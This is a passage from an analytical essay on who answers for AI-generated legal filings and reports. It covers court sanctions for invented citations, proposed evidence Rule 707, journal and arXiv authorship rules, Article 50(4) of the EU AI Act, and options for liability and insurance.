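| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

About 90% of the first 712 decisions date from 2025, or fewer than two a day. The list has therefore grown about three times as fast in 2026, at a roughly constant pace. Some of the 2026 additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

This pattern does not show whether sanctions work. If lawyers' use of AI has grown while the number of cases has held steady, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen. But the number could also have held steady because judges stopped writing about minor errors, or because one person can add only a limited number of cases a day. Testing this properly would require checking the citations in a random sample of all filings, then comparing courts before and after they changed their rules or penalties.

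Penalties may have a limited deterrent effect. They discourage people who know they are taking a risk, but Schwartz believed ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. Few lawyers can plausibly claim this now, although some may believe it of a specialised legal product. Mukunda notes that many cases involve small firms or people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of *Mata*. Knowledge of the risk and a written policy did not prevent the failure at Sullivan & Cromwell.

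### Existing duties, disclosure, certificates or bans

Some courts rely on the duties that lawyers already have. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia has no standing orders on AI, but one of its judges has warned that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions. This approach applies one rule to every error, and courts don't have to define AI. But Rule 11, the federal rule on sanctions for improper filings, has gaps. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing the filing within 21 days. If the judge raises the matter instead, some circuits allow sanctions only when the lawyer acted in bad faith.

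Other judges have ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI. Disclosure helps the judge and the other side see where to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the text. It also becomes less informative as AI spreads into ordinary word processors and legal databases. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* finds disclosure orders "rife with problems", though its title suggests little confidence in Rule 11 either.

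The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. An article in Texas Lawbook objected that this largely repeated existing rules and could cause side disputes about compliance. The court dropped the proposal in 2024, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025).

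Florida's Supreme Court has since amended its rules so that filers verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This certification is useful whether or not the lawyer used AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* explains that the court wanted one statewide requirement to replace individual judges' differing requirements. In May 2026 a federal judge in Florida asked the national rules committee to add a similar certification to Rule 11 to prevent more standing orders (Barksdale, 2026). According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the papers for the committee's October meeting advised against the change because judges already have the tools they need.

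Moseley (2025) argued to the same federal rulemakers that a lawyer cannot comply with Rule 11 while using AI for legal research or drafting. He would allow it for checking spelling and perhaps grammar. This goes too far, because a lawyer who reads every cited case has made the inquiry Rule 11 requires, however they found the cases. The Supreme Court of New South Wales has a narrower ban that is easier to defend. Since February 2025, it has barred the use of generative AI to draft affidavits and witness statements, which should contain what the witness knows. It allows AI in written submissions if the author verifies that the citations are real, accurate and relevant, without relying solely on another AI tool.

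The New South Wales rule fits the evidence on model reviewers most closely, since two models can miss the same error. It may be stricter than necessary for confirming that a case exists, because ordinary software can look the case up.

### When the output is the evidence

Rule 11 works because a person signs the brief. When a party offers a machine's output as evidence, the other side may have nobody to question. If an expert relies on AI, the judge can test that reliance under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. But a party might present the output through someone who only ran the program and cannot explain how it works.

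Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if it would count as expert testimony from a person. The drafters' example was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

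Proposed Rule 707 drew more than 70 written comments, and many critics objected to its scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated", read literally, covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, feared that courts would apply the stricter test to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) rejected the rule's premise, arguing that AI output is not testimony and expresses no human opinion. Others warned that the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy parties.

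Critics and supporters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness, in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), had searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal trials. Both could be right, because a search for generative AI would miss older technology such as facial recognition. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny that human experts face.

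In May 2026 the committee responsible decided not to advance the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

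Suppose residents sue a city over air pollution and offer a deep research agent's report that closing a street would cut nitrogen dioxide by 18%. The employee who typed the question could not say whether the agent had read its sources correctly. Under the revised draft, the residents would normally need an expert who could. The draft's explanatory note suggests that the judge consider whether:

- the data behind the system suit the case;
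- anyone has validated the system in similar conditions;
- it keeps records that allow others to reproduce or audit the output;
- people independent of the developer have evaluated it and can get access to it;
- the other side has received enough information about how it works.

A provenance record and a measured error rate would help with several of these points. The note advises judges to exclude evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, unless an expert can describe the system's training and show that it rarely makes mistakes. Even then, the other side can't cross-examine the system, so the note suggests warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

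The proposal does not cover deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or documents that a party presents as genuine. The committee has drafted a separate rule on these but has not published it for comment. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge.

Baker Botts reports that technology experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Before that meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. Until a rule takes effect, a party can often introduce an AI-generated estimate of damages by showing only that it is relevant and authentic,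 according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

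## Who answers for a report that no person wrote?

Courts can punish whoever signed a filing, but most AI-written reports never come before a judge. Journals, arXiv and the EU each try to ensure that a person or organisation answers for the text. OpenAI has gone further by taking responsibility for proofs while denying that any person wrote them. These arrangements deal more with who must check and correct a report than with who compensates people harmed by its errors.

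When one person writes a report, that person gets credit for the work, knows how it was done, has a duty to correct it, and bears liability, which is the legal obligation to pay for harm. An automated pipeline can separate these four parts of authorship from one another.

In a hypothetical case, a consultancy in an EU country sells a city council a 200-page report on street closures. An AI pipeline researched and wrote it. A manager reads the report in an hour, about 18 seconds a page, and signs it. The main recommendation rests on a study that does not exist, and the council spends €2 million on barriers that do not improve air quality. The pipeline did the work that would normally earn credit, and any record of how it did so is in its logs. The council expects the manager to correct the report but will seek to recover its €2 million from the firm.

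### Why journals refuse to list a model as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets authorship rules that many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to its data or their interpretation;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
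3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A model could arguably meet the first two criteria, but it cannot meet the fourth. Nature and its sister journals adopted this reasoning early. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) quotes their rule that authorship carries accountability, which AI tools cannot take on. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, added in *Authorship and AI tools* that a model cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity.

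ICMJE's criteria also exclude some people, such as those who only supervise a research group. The manager in the invented case approved the final version and may have agreed to be accountable. But an hour is too short to review 200 pages critically, and the manager may have contributed nothing to the research. If nobody else at the firm did more, the report has no author by these criteria.

People must still answer for a report that no person wrote. ICMJE holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, whether or not they qualify as authors. It also expects the corresponding author to be available after publication to answer criticism and supply data. If a pipeline kept no provenance record, its manager could agree to do this but would have little to supply.

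Journals also want to know what the model did. In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI that tells authors to disclose which tool they used and what they used it for. Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, sorts uses of AI into permitted, cautionary and forbidden. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* forbids giving authorship or accountability to an AI system and presenting model-generated hypotheses, analyses or conclusions as human work.

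These two prohibitions leave no obvious way to credit a paper that a model produced alone. The people submitting it may not name the model in the byline, and naming only themselves could suggest that the ideas were theirs. The guidance avoids this problem by also advising authors not to use AI to write entire manuscripts or interpret data.

### Giving the credit to the machine

OpenAI faced this question when it released ten mathematical results in August 2026. It argued that claiming human authorship would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". It credited the arguments to its system but took responsibility for their correctness.

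The disagreement with the journals is narrower than it looks, since Springer Nature also forbids presenting a model's conclusions as human. Readers look to a byline to learn who did the work and who will answer for it. When a model generated a proof alone, a human byline is misleading about who did the work and a model byline is misleading about who will answer for it, so OpenAI stated the two separately.

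Journals could do the same without making a model an author. ICMJE already encourages them to publish what each contributor did, and they could include what the model did. They would still need a new role for a person who checked the work and accepts responsibility for it but did none of the research, because that person doesn't meet ICMJE's first criterion for authorship.

OpenAI's promise covers less than an author's would. It concerns correctness, so it does not cover the complaint that the sphere-packing paper used a mathematician's earlier argument without credit. An author could also explain how they found a proof. OpenAI instead published the model's own account, which Willison (2026) describes as a reconstruction from reasoning traces that the company has not released. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the account is accurate.

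OpenAI's withdrawals and revisions after its October release show that an organisation can correct work it does not claim to have written.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in 2025, went further and required AI authorship. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that existing bans give researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did. James Zou of Stanford University, one of the organisers, made the same point to *Science*, in an article quoted on Picciano's blog. The argument is plausible, although the organisers had no measure of how much AI use the bans conceal.

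All 48 papers presented at Agents4Science listed an AI as lead author. The rules required the AI to do the coding and writing and make the figures. People could suggest ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but had to document their part. Papers written without any human input were also welcome.

These rules made the credit more honest but made no one in particular responsible for correcting errors. AI reviewers assessed every submission, human experts looked only at the top-rated ones, and authors had no chance to revise. The organisers expected errors, kept papers and reviews public, and invited readers to point out mistakes. Chen and colleagues' audit did find errors. This approach is reasonable for an experiment meant to expose the weaknesses of AI research, but a council that acts on a report needs someone who is obliged to correct it.

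### A one-year ban from arXiv

arXiv lets authors use language models but makes them answer for the output. Under its code of conduct, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban where there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a model wrote. FlowingData (2026) quotes his reasoning that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

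CERN Courier (2026) reports that references to nonexistent papers count as evidence, as does a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. According to Analytics Insight, moderators flag the problem, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

Accounts differ on what happens after the ban. Analytics Insight says that a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's later papers before they can appear on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier in July that arXiv imposes this condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and typically lifts it after three papers have met it.

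arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. A researcher on a three-person paper could therefore lose a year because of references that a colleague added. This is harsh, but it gives every author a reason to look at the reference list. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration, which has to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance.

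The ban will deter authors only if arXiv catches enough of those who break it. Research-integrity experts welcomed it but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated that most invented references got past arXiv's moderators, which supports that doubt, although the estimate predates the announcement. arXiv now uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson says that detection tools soon go out of date as models and users change.

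Conferences can penalise a paper as well as its authors. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and made them responsible for their papers' content. A violation could lead to desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without completing its review.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Journal and arXiv rules do not apply to consultancies, companies or news sites, but in the EU, Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers some of what they publish. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. A deployer that publishes a text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. Apart from a provision for law enforcement, the only exception is for text that has undergone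 human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments adopted that summer, known as the AI Omnibus, kept that date and gave extra time, until 2 December 2026, only to providers of existing systems that must add machine-readable marks under Article 50(2). Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), text generated before 2 August but published on or after that date also needs a label.

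The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include public administration, health, the environment, and economic or scientific developments that people may want to debate. The rule covers investor reports on a listed company's website, for example, but not internal documents or a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations. The street closure report would probably fall outside the rule while it stayed between the firm and the council. The consultancy example does not establish who has to label such a report if the client later puts it online.

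For human review, the guidelines require people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy do not count. In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits articles, a human editor then superficially checks the grammar, and the articles still need a label. Even excellent automated checks are therefore not enough to qualify a pipeline for the exception.

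The manager's hour of review would not qualify either, because nobody can check the facts in 200 pages at 18 seconds a page. It could qualify if specialists had already checked the sources and the analysis and the manager had read their findings, since the guidelines accept "professional validation chains" as a form of review. But this exception would no longer apply if the firm then asked a model to rewrite a chapter, because it does not cover reports that AI has substantively changed after sign-off.

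The second condition is easier to meet. Editorial responsibility can belong to an individual, an editorial board or a company, so no individual has to be named. Under the guidelines, the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, employees who work under an organisation's instructions are not separate deployers, so a fine for a missing label would fall on the consultancy, not its manager. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two.

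The fine is for a missing label, not for false statements, so a labelled report full of errors can still comply. If a report has had proper review, its publisher need not disclose the use of AI, whereas ICMJE requires disclosure even from authors who checked every word. The EU's approach gives publishers a reason to pay for review if they think a label would put readers off. But a reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a person wrote the text, an expert reviewed it or the publisher broke the law.

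### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were debating who is to blame for a machine's mistakes long before machines wrote reports. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions. But a machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote or can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

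His argument does not excuse the manager. Nobody could have predicted that the model would invent that particular study, but a report does no harm until someone releases it, and the manager controlled the release. By 2026, a consultant should also know that models invent references, and looking up the study would have taken minutes.

The argument is stronger for errors that careful review would miss. Suppose every study in the report is real, but the model chose a slightly unrepresentative set for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Two specialists spend a week on the report and find nothing wrong. If the closures then fail, it is hard to blame the specialists, the manager or the developer.

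### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, examines the opposite problem, in which blame falls on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that in both cases, accounts that focused on human error obscured how the control systems had contributed.

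The signature alone does not show whether this describes the manager. If the firm expected the manager to approve six such reports a day, with no access to the sources and no power to delay a client, most of the blame belongs to whoever set those terms. The manager deserves the blame if they had a week, a list of unchecked references and the authority to refuse, but chose to spend only an hour. An investigator should ask about workload and authority as well as who signed. The first situation may become more common where AI has doubled each reviewer's work, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

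### Assigning duties in advance

Some philosophers reply that organisations can prevent responsibility gaps. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap would result from people's decisions about how to design and manage a technology, rather than from the technology alone. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), divide the problem into gaps in blame, explaining one's actions to others, public accountability, and the duty to prevent harm. An organisation can assign that duty before anything goes wrong.

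The consultancy could have made one person responsible for looking up every source and another for the analysis. It could have let the manager sign only after seeing both sets of results, and told the council which office would handle corrections. When the false study came to light, the consultancy would have known which duty someone had neglected.

Assigning a duty can also create a crumple zone if the person gets no time, evidence or power to stop the release. It also can't supply information that the pipeline never recorded. But it weakens Matthias's conclusion, because his conditions apply to blame and not to promises. People can promise to correct a report or pay for its errors without being able to predict them, just as insurers cover storm damage they can't predict. In the example with the unrepresentative studies, nobody may deserve blame, but the firm can still owe the council a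 corrected report and a partial refund.

### Who pays?

The table applies five remedies to the invented case.

| Remedy | What it offers the council | Main weakness | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signatory | A person who has to explain the report | The manager cannot pay €2 million and may not have had time to check | Yes, with lawyers, auditors and arXiv authors |
| Liability of the deploying organisation | Compensation from the consultancy | The council may have to prove carelessness and that the error caused its loss | Yes, against Air Canada |
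| Developer liability | A claim against the company that made the model | The developer warned users to check, and the consultancy chose to rely on the output | People have sued, with little success so far |
| Contract terms | A refund, a correction or an agreed sum | People outside the contract normally get nothing | Yes, in Deloitte's partial refund to Australia |
| Insurance | Money even if the consultancy cannot pay | The policy may exclude AI errors | Insurers sell it, but claims are rarely public |

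The clearest precedent for holding the deploying organisation liable is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers, and Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. A chatbot's answer to one passenger is much simpler than a 200-page report, but a consultancy that blamed its model would probably fare no better.

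Developers have been harder to hold liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a council that lost money by following bad advice could not claim under it.

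Contracts are more flexible because the council can negotiate the terms before it buys. It could require a provenance record, a check of every source, corrections for five years and a fixed payment for each invented reference. A refund would return only the consultancy's fee, which may be far less than the €2 million. It would do nothing for shopkeepers who lost customers when the streets closed, just as Deloitte's refund did nothing for jobseekers.

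For most reports, it seems best for the deploying organisation to bear the main liability. It chooses the pipeline, sets the reviewer's workload and earns the fee, so it can prevent errors more cheaply than the council. A named signatory is still useful, because someone who expects to answer questions about the report has a reason to read it, but the signatory should not bear the liability alone.

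Insurance can then spread the cost of the remaining errors. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers some losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To price the policy, an insurer needs to know how often the tool fails, so it may ask a consultancy for measured error rates, which few developers of research systems publish.
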